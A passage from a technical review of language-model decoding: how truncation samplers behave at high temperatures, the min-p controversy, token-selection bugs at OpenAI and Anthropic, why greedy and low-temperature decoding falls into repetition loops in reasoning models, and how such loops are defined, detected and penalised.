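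Gemma-4-31B was an exception. Its agents resolved 49% to 55% of fresh issues at T = 1.5 under every rule. When it wrote fiction at that temperature, top-p still kept a median of one token per step, compared with tens of thousands in several other models. Gemma limits the size of its final logits, and the researchers suspect that this keeps its distribution peaked, but they didn't test this separately.

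The coding results are the strongest part of the study because they don't rely on a language model's grading and the gap appeared again on new issues. However, they come from a single agent program, and T = 2 is useful mainly for exposing the mechanism, since nobody has much reason to run a coding agent at that temperature.

### What changes at ordinary temperatures

At T = 1, the seven samplers resolved between 33 and 37 of the 100 issues, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In a version with 50 issues and more steps per attempt, they resolved 46% to 56%. When the researchers repeated that version, the range was 30% to 42%, and top-p fell from 46% to 38%. Repeating the test changed the results about as much as changing the sampler did.

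Most deployments run at or below this temperature. La Rosa lists defaults of 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.0 for the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs. An operator who keeps such a default and uses a standard truncation rule will probably see little difference from switching to another rule. High-temperature collapse is mainly a risk for people who raise the temperature, usually to get more varied text.

Removing truncation altogether can hurt long outputs even at T = 1. On the structured-output test, models scored 23% without truncation and 29% with top-p. Some models also lose accuracy at relatively low temperatures. Llama-3.1-8B had already lost 8 points on La Rosa's multiple-choice questions by T = 1, and min-p and top-nσ each scored about 11 points higher than plain sampling.

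Long reasoning can also narrow the margin. Qwen3.8-27B solved 61% to 64% of a set of programming problems under every sampling rule at temperatures up to 1. At temperature 1.3, it solved 51% with top-p 0.95 and about 63% with each of the other rules.

Truncation rules can score similarly at T = 1 and still all produce poor text. When Roush and colleagues forced ten models to write 16,000 tokens of fiction, scores under every truncation rule fell from about 5 out of 10 at the start of the text to about 2.5 at the end. Most of these texts ended in loops, and a repetition penalty reduced the looping without improving quality.

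### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues presented min-p as better than top-p in both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, chose their paper for an oral presentation in 2025. Their tests of Mistral 7B on grade-school math show where the advantage lay:

| Accuracy | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
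| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

Min-p clearly delayed the collapse, but the model had still lost about half its accuracy by T = 1.5. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the model scored 26.3% with min-p at T = 2 and 6.5% with top-p. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%, and the model never scored above 30% at any temperature. The gap at T = 2 mostly shows that the model could still state an answer with min-p, and is only weak evidence about its reasoning.

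Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and found serious problems. The original paper left out a third of the human ratings, those for plain temperature sampling. It also claimed that min-p beat top-p "consistently" on the basis of one test that pooled all the settings. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate comparisons, using the settings meant to give high diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five, but after they corrected for the number of tests, only its advantage over plain sampling in quality at T = 3 remained significant.

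They also ran a much larger math test, with nine models in base and instruction-tuned versions, 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation rule. When every sampler had the same number of attempts to find its best score, min-p scored about the same as the others. With a different prompt format, it scored highest for 2 of 12 models.

Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings and withdrew a claim that 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, a figure they got by searching for the phrase "min-p". They ran a second human study and kept their conclusion that min-p is better. Schaeffer and colleagues read the new study as further evidence against that conclusion, because min-p was rated higher only in conditions where ratings were lower than at other settings.

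Much of the disagreement over min-p comes from how the samplers were compared. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the best score each sampler could reach at any temperature, so every sampler could be scored at a low temperature, where truncation hardly matters. Nguyen and colleagues compared samplers at the same temperature, reasoning that users often choose one and keep it. Min-p can limit the damage when a user sets T = 2 even if it doesn't raise the best achievable score.

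La Rosa's results fit both findings. In six models that kept their accuracy as the temperature rose, no truncation rule beat plain sampling by more than 3.3 points at T = 0.7 or T = 1. With only 50 questions per task, the study is too small to rule out a gain of up to 9 points. In the fragile models at T = 1.3, every rule helped, and the best one brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. Roush and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the min-p paper, likewise report that most samplers perform about the same at T = 1.

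The evidence therefore supports min-p as protection at high temperatures, but not as a general improvement. *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (Schaeffer, 2026) makes a similar criticism of P-less, that much of the method's reported advantage comes from high temperatures and its results at T = 1 are mixed.

High temperatures are worth protecting only if they add enough diversity, which La Rosa didn't measure. In the first human study, the average diversity rating for min-p's high-diversity setting was 7.7 out of 10 at T = 1, 8.0 at T = 2 and 7.7 at T = 3, with a standard error of about 0.2. Each rating covered just three stories, so this is weak evidence, but it gives little reason to go above T = 1.

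### When the server picks the wrong token

Truncation protects an output only if the software computes and uses the probabilities correctly. Faults at OpenAI and Anthropic produced wrong tokens without anyone raising the temperature.

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving nonsensical answers. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes them to an optimization that introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The kernels returned incorrect results on certain GPU configurations, so the model chose slightly wrong numbers and produced words that made no sense together.

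Users noticed the problem first, and Gizmodo reported that they posted screenshots of the answers. *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (Inquirer Technology, 2024) reported that developers described nonexistent words and incomplete sentences. OpenAI said it was investigating, and seven minutes later it said it had identified the problem. It didn't explain why its tests had missed the bug. One plausible reason is that the bug occurred only on particular GPU configurations, so a test on other machines would have passed.

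Anthropic had two token-selection faults in August 2025, and they were harder to recognize. The first was a misconfiguration on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week, until Anthropic reversed the configuration change on September 2.

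The second fault was the compiler bug in the approximate search for the most likely tokens. It could drop the most likely token, which no truncation rule can restore. In the soup example, losing "hot" would leave "salty" at 67%, "cold" at 24% and "purple" at 9%, so the sentence would probably still make sense. But when only one token is correct, such as a closing bracket in a program, losing it guarantees an error.

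Anthropic had seen a related symptom in December 2024, when its servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. Engineers traced this to parts of the calculation that ran at different numerical precision and gave different results for which token was most likely. They added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after fixing the precision problem, not realizing that the workaround had also been hiding the bug in the approximate search.

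User complaints also revealed these faults, but much more slowly. Reports of poor answers began in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only when they became more frequent and persistent late in the month. During the same period, a separate bug was sending some requests to the wrong servers, so some users had serious problems while others had none. Anthropic removed the faulty token-selection code from Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and from Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports that matched the bug.

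Anthropic admits that its evaluations were too noisy and didn't capture what users were describing, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A response with a stray Thai word in the middle can get full marks on a benchmark that checks only the final answer, even though a user would notice the error immediately. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

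Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters before each release, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. The character check would catch Thai in an English answer, but not a fluent sentence in which the most likely word was missing. To fix that fault, Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

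## Why greedy decoding falls into loops

Greedy decoding never picks a token from the unlikely tail, so it avoids the collapse that high temperatures cause. But it tends to fall into loops, which often continue until the output reaches the length limit.

The problem predates reasoning models. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens, and counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding produced such an ending in 74% of texts and beam search in 29%, compared with 0.3% for human text. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens gave 0.8% at T = 1 but 9% at T = 0.7, so a low temperature can bring loops back even when the program samples at random.

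Greedy text was also much more predictable than human text, with a perplexity of 1.5 compared with 12.4. A perplexity of 1.5 means that the average token was about as uncertain as a choice between 1.5 equally likely options. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so text made up only of the most likely words isn't typical of human writing. That could explain why greedy text is dull, but not why it repeats one sentence forever. The repetition is more closely related to another of their findings, that a phrase became more probable each time it was repeated, even if it consisted of random words.

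### How repetition feeds itself

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect, called self-reinforcement, in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, books and a random-word generator. They pasted each sentence 100 times in a row and recorded the probability the model gave every token in every copy.

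A language model gives "oranges" some probability after "I love", and usually a higher one after "I love oranges. I love". In all three sets of sentences tested, more than 90% of tokens were more probable the second time a sentence appeared than the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. They rose fastest for sentences that were likely to begin with, which is the kind greedy decoding produces. The model did not learn this tendency from many direct examples, since only about 0.02% of sentences in its training text immediately repeat the one before.

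Greedy decoding depends only on which token ranks first, so Xu and colleagues also tracked the share of tokens in each copy that had become more probable and now ranked first. This share rose with repetition too. Greedy decoding repeats a ten-token sentence only if all ten tokens rank first in turn. If even one ranks second, the program picks a different token and the text diverges. After one or two copies, a few tokens may still not rank first. Once all ten do, the program writes the sentence again, which adds another copy to the context and usually makes the next one at least as likely. Because greedy decoding makes no random draws, the loop ends only if the top-ranked token changes at some point in the sentence.

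With sampling, the chance of leaving a loop depends on the temperature and on the gap Δ between the logit of the repeated token and that of its strongest competitor. The competitor is exp(−Δ/T) times as likely as the repeated token. Over N tokens, the expected number of exits is therefore about N × exp(−Δ/T), which reaches 1 when

T = Δ / ln N

With a gap of 8, the formula gives a temperature of about 1.2 for an exit within 1,000 tokens and about 0.8 for an exit within 30,000. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, tested this relationship on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of older open models. The gap grew as a loop continued and then levelled off, and the temperature needed to escape fell as the text got longer, as the formula predicts. Larger models needed a higher temperature to leave the same kind of loop. A model that escapes may also soon fall back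 into the loop, because the repeated text remains in its context.

### Which parts of the network copy text

Language models contain many attention heads, small units that each use the earlier text in a different way. Some of them, called induction heads, do a simple kind of copying. According to *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), if the current token appeared earlier, an induction head attends to the token that followed it and makes that token more likely to come next. When the text reaches "love" for the second time, the head attends to the "oranges" that followed the first "love" and makes "oranges" more likely.

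Models need induction heads to repeat a name correctly or follow a pattern in the prompt. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which removing these heads destroyed most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), repetition starts when induction heads dominate the logits and suppress the contribution of other heads. Certain neurons in later layers then amplify the copying signal.

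Induction heads copy earlier text, so they can't fully explain why the first repetition happens. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, looked for a separate cause. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia models continue them greedily, which led to repetition in 82% of cases. For each repeated passage, they built a second prompt that contained the passage twice. Both prompts led the model to write the same repeated text, so any internal difference had to come from how the repetition began.

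In natural loops, the repeated tokens had a high probability from the start, whereas with the copied prompts their probability started low and rose steeply over the first few repetitions. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, one attention head strongly favoured the repeated token only in natural loops, and another did so only with copied prompts. Two heads were active in both cases, but in natural loops their activity peaked only at the second repetition. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a process other than copying starts natural loops, and that copying contributes once the context contains two identical passages.

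This fits the self-reinforcement results well, but the method shows only which token each head favours. The researchers didn't switch heads off to see whether the loop would stop, so a head that favours the repeated token may not be causing the loop.

Researchers also disagree about what causes this tendency. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes one camp that attributes it to repetitive training text and another that attributes it to copying circuits in the trained network. The two explanations are compatible, since the amount of repetition in the training text affects whether induction heads, a type of copying circuit, form at all. The best causal evidence for the data explanation comes from training GPT-2 on more and less repetitive text, so it covers few models.

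### Loops in reasoning models

Larger models and better training data made loops less common in ordinary chat models, but reasoning models brought them back. Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025 (*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, 2025, presented at ICML 2026). They generated 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. An answer counted as looping if it contained the same long phrase at least 20 times.

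All nine models looped at low temperatures, and most looped less as the temperature rose. The table shows the share of looping answers at temperature 0. Several of the models are distilled, meaning developers trained them on text generated by a stronger model, called the teacher.

| Model | Looping at T = 0 |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
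| Qwen 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B, distilled from QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B, distilled from QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Pipis and colleagues base their main conclusion on the gap between OpenThinker3 1.5B, which looped in 30% of answers, and its teacher, which looped in 4%. A student that had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so this student's probabilities must differ from the teacher's in some way that increases looping. The researchers call these differences errors in learning. Larger students looped less, which fits this explanation because they can usually imitate the teacher more closely.

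The 20 answers per problem at temperature 0 differ only through serving nondeterminism, so they carry much less information than 20 random draws. The effective sample size is closer to 60, the number of problems, than to the total number of answers. With a sample that small, the gap between 76% and 37% is still convincing, but the gap between 10% and 4% isn't.

Harder problems generally caused more loops. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3 1.5B looped on 51% of answers to the hard problems and 13% to the easy ones. The two Phi-4 models looped more on the easy problems. After finding and presenting the answer, they often endlessly repeated a remark about writing it in plain text, and they reached that point more often on easy problems.

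Reasoning models also looped more than ordinary chat models from the same families. Pipis and colleagues think this is because reasoning traces often return to earlier material, for example to restate the problem or check a result, and a model trained on them learns to do the same.

### When an easy step beats a useful one

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which errors in learning could cause loops. In one, a model can't identify which of several useful steps is right, but can always take an easy step that makes no progress, such as repeating a known fact.

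Suppose the training data contain n equally common kinds of situation. In situation i, the next step is either a useful step a_i that is specific to that situation, with probability 1 − p, or an easy step a_0 that is the same in every situation, with probability p. Suppose also that the model can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use one set of probabilities for all of them, with q_0 for the easy step and q_1 to q_n for the useful ones.

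Training minimizes the average of −ln q over the steps that occur in the data. In this case the average is

loss = −p ln q_0 − ((1 − p)/n) × (ln q_1 + ... + ln q_n)

The probabilities have to add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one step to another can't reduce the loss, so the rate of improvement must be the same number μ for every step:

p/q_0 = μ and (1 − p)/(n q_i) = μ

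This gives q_0 = p/μ and q_i = (1 − p)/(nμ). Adding up all the probabilities gives 1/μ, which must equal 1, so μ = 1 and

q_0 = p and q_i = (1 − p)/n

In the paper's Proposition 3.1, the easy step has probability p, and the remaining probability is divided equally among n useful steps. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy step whenever p > (1 − p)/n.

For example, suppose the easy step has probability 0.2 in the training data and there are five useful steps that the imperfect learner can't tell apart. A perfect learner gives the right useful step 0.8 and the easy step 0.2, so greedy decoding makes progress. The imperfect learner gives each useful step 0.8/5 = 0.16. The easy step now ranks first, although the useful steps still have 80% of the probability in total. If the easy step leads back to the same point, greedy decoding chooses it again.

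Sampling at T = 1 breaks this loop quickly, because the model then picks the easy step only one time in five. But sampling doesn't help the model identify the right useful step, which it picks only 16% of the time. If every other choice leads back to the same point, the model needs an average of 6.25 attempts to make progress, compared with 1.25 for a perfect learner.

OpenThinker3 1.5B produced a trace much like this on a problem that was to find the probability that the letter G appears in the last of six alphabetically sorted two-letter words. With greedy decoding, the model correctly counted the ways to pair the letters, then kept restating that each word was a sorted pair. The researchers cut the trace just before the final loop and drew 50 continuations from the student and 50 from the teacher at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, acting as grader, found a key insight in 1 of the student's continuations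 and 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, the counts were 8 and 32.

The proposition does not fully apply to real text, because a reasoning step usually takes many tokens and greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If all five useful steps began with the word "Next", that word would have a probability of 0.8, and greedy decoding would choose it over the first word of the easy step. The argument works best when the useful steps begin with different tokens.

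### The star-graph experiments

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks on a route-finding task in which each step is a single token. The map is star-shaped. A start point leads to a centre, five arms extend from the centre, and the goal is at the end of one arm. The network gets a scrambled list of links and must write a route. Only the choice at the centre is hard, because every point on an arm has just one way forward.

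The training routes moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. If the network can't tell the five arms apart, each arm gets 0.7/5 = 0.14, which is less than the 0.3 for going back, so greedy decoding goes back. An 85-million-parameter network with greedy decoding did go back and forth between the start and the centre. It reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, compared with 20% for guessing an arm. With shorter arms, the choice at the centre was easier to learn and greedy decoding didn't loop.

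Limiting the network's size had a similar effect. In another test with short arms, a 12-layer network never looped under greedy decoding, while a 2-layer network returned from the centre to the start about 10 times per route and a 1-layer network about 53 times. This fits the finding that smaller reasoning models loop more.

The other proposed cause doesn't require a hard choice. The researchers changed the training routes so that each followed a randomly chosen arm to the end and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. A perfect learner would give every arm a probability of 0.2. The trained network came close, but it gave a few arms slightly more than 0.2, and it favoured mostly the same arms on later visits. The most probable arm was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the centre.

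A difference between probabilities of 0.21 and 0.19 barely affects sampling, but it makes greedy decoding follow the same wrong arm repeatedly. The network solved 44% of the tests with greedy decoding and about 99% at every positive temperature tested. The second-ranked choice stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never took it. The network copying its own earlier choices can't explain this, so the researchers conclude that its errors are correlated over time.

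OpenThinker3 1.5B did something similar on a problem about numbers divisible by 22. It repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. Later it fell into a second loop while listing sets of three digits. The teacher recovered every time when it continued from the earlier contradiction, but when the researchers gave it the text up to the second loop, it looped in all five greedy continuations. A context full of confused repetition can apparently make a model loop on a problem it would otherwise have solved.

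In real traces, the probability of the top token rose towards 1 as a loop continued, consistent with the self-reinforcement experiments. The star graph shows that a small amount of training data may be enough to cause this. The researchers replaced 0.1% of the training routes with endless trips between start and centre. The new network behaved almost normally at first, but once it had made a few such trips, the probability of another rose towards 1. At T = 0.2, the average number of trips increased from 6 to 34. A few repetitive web pages might have the same effect on a language model.

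The star-graph experiments show that these mechanisms can cause loops, but not how many of the loops in real models they cause. Each step in the star graph is a single token with a known correct probability, whereas a step in a mathematical argument can take many forms. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their detailed evidence from real reasoning consists of two problems and one small student model. They also retrained the star-graph networks after a reader pointed out a software error. This changed some details, such as how strongly the added loops affected the correlated-errors task, but not the main conclusions.

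### Repeated ideas before repeated text

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied what happens just before a loop. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, including long calculations and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. They distinguished loops of digits, which almost all kinds of model produced, from loops of sentences, which were much more common in reasoning models.

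The researchers sorted the network's internal state for each sentence into one of 200 groups, so that sentences with similar content usually fell into the same group. In traces that ended in sentence loops, the output began to cycle through the same few groups before it repeated exact wording. The sentences in these groups were mostly expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, maybe I misread the problem."

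In the OpenThinker3 trace about the letter G, the model also rephrased the rule about sorted pairs many times before it began repeating one wording. A loop can therefore begin before any sentence repeats, and a program that looks only for identical text will detect it late.

According to Duan and colleagues, sentence loops start when the model can't find a solution but doesn't stop. Just before a loop, words such as "Wait" and "But" became more frequent and received more attention from the network. They treat this attention as a trigger. However, a model that is stuck will also write "Wait" more often, so comparing looping and normal traces can't show whether these changes cause the loop or are symptoms of being stuck. Once exact repetition has begun, they argue, it continues because the model tends to attend mostly to the beginning of the text and the latest tokens, and the latest tokens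 are now all copies.

Duan and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Pipis and colleagues on whether model size affects looping. Duan and colleagues report no significant link between the two and suggest that limited capacity isn't the cause. But their figures do show a link among the Qwen models distilled from the original DeepSeek-R1. At T = 0.1, the 7B model looped on 92% of LoopBench problems, the 14B model on 76% and the 32B model on 67%. The newer Qwen3 models don't show this trend. Size seems to matter within some families, but differences in training between families can easily hide its effect.

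The digit loops need more caution because some may be correct answers. One LoopBench problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. Yet the benchmark counts any repeating run of more than 500 digits as a loop.

### Is a higher temperature only a stopgap?

Raising the temperature reduces loops. The table gives the share of LoopBench problems on which three distilled Qwen models and two other reasoning models fell into sentence loops. The researchers also loosened top-k as they raised the temperature and used a repetition penalty throughout, so the drop isn't due to temperature alone.

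| Model | T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 61% | 45% | 4% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 45% | 37% | 2% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 45% | 36% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 33% | 13% | 9% |

Pipis and colleagues nevertheless call temperature a stopgap, because it does not correct the errors in learning. At high temperatures the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped, but they still wrote much longer answers than their teacher. The star graph gives a cleaner comparison. In a version of the hard-choice task where the training routes sometimes explored wrong arms, the network at T = 1 averaged 67 tokens per route, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal within the token limit 72% of the time, while a perfect learner would almost always succeed.

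In the correlated-errors task, sampling at T = 1 almost completely fixed the looping. The network's routes were about 30 tokens long, the same as a perfect learner's, and nearly all of them reached the goal. The network had learned almost the right probabilities, but greedy decoding exaggerated tiny differences between them. In such cases, sampling at T = 1 is more than a stopgap because it reproduces the probabilities that the model learned.

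Sampling helped one compressed model but not another. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3 models whose weights had been compressed to 2 bits each, which damages the learned probabilities. For the 32-billion-parameter model, moving from greedy decoding to T = 0.6 reduced loops from 29% to 18% of answers and raised accuracy from 61% to 65%. The 8-billion-parameter model was too badly damaged to benefit. Nearly all its answers looped or hit the length limit at both temperatures, and its accuracy stayed at 16% to 17%.

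The claim is therefore right for models with large errors, but too harsh for models with small ones. An operator can't easily tell which case applies from the loop rate alone, because a higher temperature can lower that rate in both. Answer length and accuracy are more informative. If answers remain much longer than a stronger model's after the loops stop, the model probably still has trouble finding the useful steps.

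Raising the temperature reduces repetition but eventually produces nonsense. Farid found that GPT-2 and Pythia wrote coherently only in a narrow band of temperatures between the two, and that for some prompts no temperature produced coherent text. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, was most accurate on school math at its developer's recommended temperature of 0.6. Below that, it repeated the same step until it ran out of tokens. When Farid raised the temperature only after a loop began, exact loops disappeared, but the text was no more coherent than at the best fixed temperature because the repeated text was still in the context.

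### A user report about Gemini 3 Flash

Closed models also loop, but less often. On LoopBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5% to 7% of problems at their default settings, almost always on digits.

A user report on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, describes a more disruptive case. The user was sending more than 100 programming problems at a time to a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, and wrote that 3% to 5% of requests got stuck in endless reasoning. In one, the model had to write a function that flips the middle bits of a number. It kept checking its solution on one large number after another, finding each result correct, until it reached the limit after 15,356 reasoning tokens. The service then returned part of the unfinished reasoning as if it were the final answer.

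The user had set the temperature to 0, while Gemini's documented default is 1. Several other users described similar loops, but a forum responder tried to reproduce the problem and couldn't. The report doesn't show that heavy traffic caused the loops, because the user didn't say how often the same problems looped when sent one at a time. Concurrent requests could change the rounding, which can start or prevent a loop in a greedy answer. A few of the problems may also have tended to cause loops however the user sent them.

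A controlled test of related models supports the suspicion about temperature. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested three Gemini 3 models on writing programs that build 3D objects, at temperatures from 0 to 2. At temperature 0, reasoning became much longer on the two smaller models, Flash and Flash Lite, and only slightly longer on Pro. Flash Lite used about 63,000 reasoning tokens per object when working from text descriptions. For Flash and Pro, object quality was about the same at 0, 0.7 and 1, so the extra reasoning under greedy decoding did not improve the results.

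## How loops are detected and stopped

A person can usually recognize a loop at a glance, but a program needs an exact definition. The definition has to cover a model that is stuck but exclude one that repeats itself for a good reason. Researchers define loops differently, so two loop rates are comparable only if they are based on the same definition.

### Definitions and hard cases

Pipis and colleagues counted an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens occurred in it at least 20 times, not necessarily in a row. Roush and colleagues looked for terminal loops, which last until the end of the text. They divided each text into windows of 1,000 tokens and counted a window as repetitive if repeated 32-token sequences made up at least half of it. A text had a terminal loop if, from some window onward, at least 80% of the remaining windows were repetitive. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When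 Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, required a passage of at least 4 tokens to occur at least 5 times in a row, with the repetitions together covering at least 60 tokens.

These three definitions compare exact text, so they miss a model that keeps rewording the same idea. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) splits reasoning traces at blank lines and compares the passages with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. It counts a passage as repeated if its similarity to any earlier one is at least 0.99, where 1 means identical. For agents, *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* (Duan, Shieh and colleagues) defines a loop as a series of identical or equivalent actions that make no progress on the task.

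The table applies each definition to four outputs that aren't loops.

| Definition | Data table | Song with a refrain | Proof that rechecks a step | Agent polling a server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens, 20 times | False alarm if 20 rows share a 30-token stretch | Correct | Correct | False alarm after about 20 polls with long, fixed wording |
| Terminal loop | False alarm if near-identical rows fill the rest of the text | Correct | Correct | False alarm if polling fills the rest of the text |
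| 5 times in a row | False alarm if enough identical rows are adjacent | Correct, unless one line repeats many times in a row | Correct | False alarm if every reply is identical |
| Near-identical passages | Correct if the table has no blank lines | False alarm | False alarm if the wording is the same | False alarm |
| Repeated actions | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | False alarm, unless waiting counts as progress |

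If a table's 100-token rows differ only in a one-token row number, about two thirds of its 32-token sequences are repeats, so a long table of this kind meets the first two definitions.

The definitions also miss real loops. A model that repeats a 500-token paragraph has to write about 10,000 tokens before the 20-times rule counts the answer as looping. If a table keeps repeating the same rows without a blank line, the embedding method treats it as a single passage and has no other passage to compare it with.

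Polling is the hardest case because a stuck agent and one that is right to wait can send the same command and get the same reply. They differ in whether the thing they are waiting for can still change, and the text may not show that. An operator could exempt status checks from the repetition rule and give them a time limit instead.

The number of loops detected also depends on how a loop is defined. In 1,780 outputs from three models, Chen and Wang found 309 loops when they required 3 repetitions and 30 tokens, but 169 when they required 10 repetitions and 150 tokens.

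### Which measures to report

A loop rate counts a loop that ends after six repetitions the same as one that runs for thousands of tokens. A report should therefore also give the share of tokens inside loops, the number of loops that run to the length limit, and the share of outputs that reach the limit. Chen and Wang's results for Qwen3-4B show why these measures are needed. The model produced 360 structured outputs, such as tables and JSON data, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The last column adds a repetition-counting term to DRY.

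| Measure | Developer's settings | With DRY | With DRY and count term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a loop | 75 | 44 | 8 |
| Loops that reached the limit | 59 | 31 | 0 |
| Tokens inside loops | 12.4% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| Outputs still reasoning at the limit | 38% | 32% | 34% |

Loops almost disappeared, but a third of the outputs still didn't reach an answer. Reporting loops separately from other outputs that reached the limit shows both the improvement and the remaining failures.

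### Detecting a loop before it starts

Duan and colleagues tried to detect sentence loops during the phase in which a model repeats ideas but not yet exact text. They trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum, to separate the network's internal states in looping and normal text. For each new sentence i, the classifier produces a score x_i, which is higher when the state looks more like a loop. A single high score may be noise, so they add up the evidence with a method called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

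S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r)

Here r is the average score in normal text. The sum grows when scores are above r and falls towards zero when they are below it. With r = 0.2, scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1 give sums of 0, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.9. The alarm goes off when the sum stays above a threshold for several consecutive sentences, usually three to five.

Across eight reasoning models, the method gave early warning of 64% to 76% of loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before exact repetition began. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal outputs. Without the requirement that the sum stay high, false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%.

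The false-alarm rate is a serious problem because most outputs in ordinary use don't loop, whereas half of the test outputs did. If 50 of 1,000 outputs looped, then at the rates for the 7B distilled Qwen model, the method would catch 37 loops and raise 228 false alarms, so only 14% of its alarms would be correct. The researchers set the threshold above the highest sum in a sample of about 50 normal outputs per model. The many false alarms in the test suggest that this sample was too small or unrepresentative.

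Xie and colleagues (EMNLP 2025) detect loops once they have begun. They used the embedding model to find where each of 1,000 reasoning traces per model became repetitive, and labeled every passage after that point as repetition. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the network's internal state at the blank line that ends each passage. The embedding model is too slow to run during generation, but the classifier adds almost no delay. On the 7B distilled Qwen model, the classifier was right for 90% to 94% of passages with greedy decoding. At temperature 0.6, its accuracy was similar on three of the four benchmarks but only 78% on AIME 2025.

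Duan, Shieh and colleagues found that an agent's actions became more predictable tens to hundreds of turns before it began to loop, which gives some warning. They used a standard statistical test to check whether the entropy of the agent's recent actions tended to be lower than in normal runs.

### Raising the temperature

Sampling helps reasoning models that loop under greedy decoding. Roush and colleagues found that 50% to 61% of greedy reasoning traces on two sets of competition math problems ended in a loop. On one set, accuracy was 31% with greedy decoding and 41% with top-nσ sampling at temperature 0.6.

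A truncation rule can cancel this benefit. With top-p 0.9, once the repeated token has a probability of at least 90%, the rule removes all other tokens, and the chance of leaving the loop at that step is zero. If the software first applies a temperature of 0.7, a probability of about 82% is enough. Chen and Wang pasted repeated passages into 11 models and found that top-p 0.9 left no chance of leaving the loop for 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model, even after many repetitions. Without truncation, the models always had some chance of leaving.

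However, a tiny chance makes little practical difference. For Qwen3-4B's structured outputs, turning truncation off at temperature 0.6 only reduced the number of loops that reached the limit from 59 to 53. Raising the temperature to 1 as well reduced it to 24. The same change removed all such loops from Llama-3.1-8B, but the model produced only 47% of the requested items, down from 66%.

### Repetition penalties

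A presence penalty doesn't grow as a loop continues, so a strong enough loop can persist despite it. If the repeated token has a probability of 99.9% and the alternatives have no penalty, a penalty of 2 lowers that probability only to 99.3%, and top-p 0.9 still removes all the alternatives.

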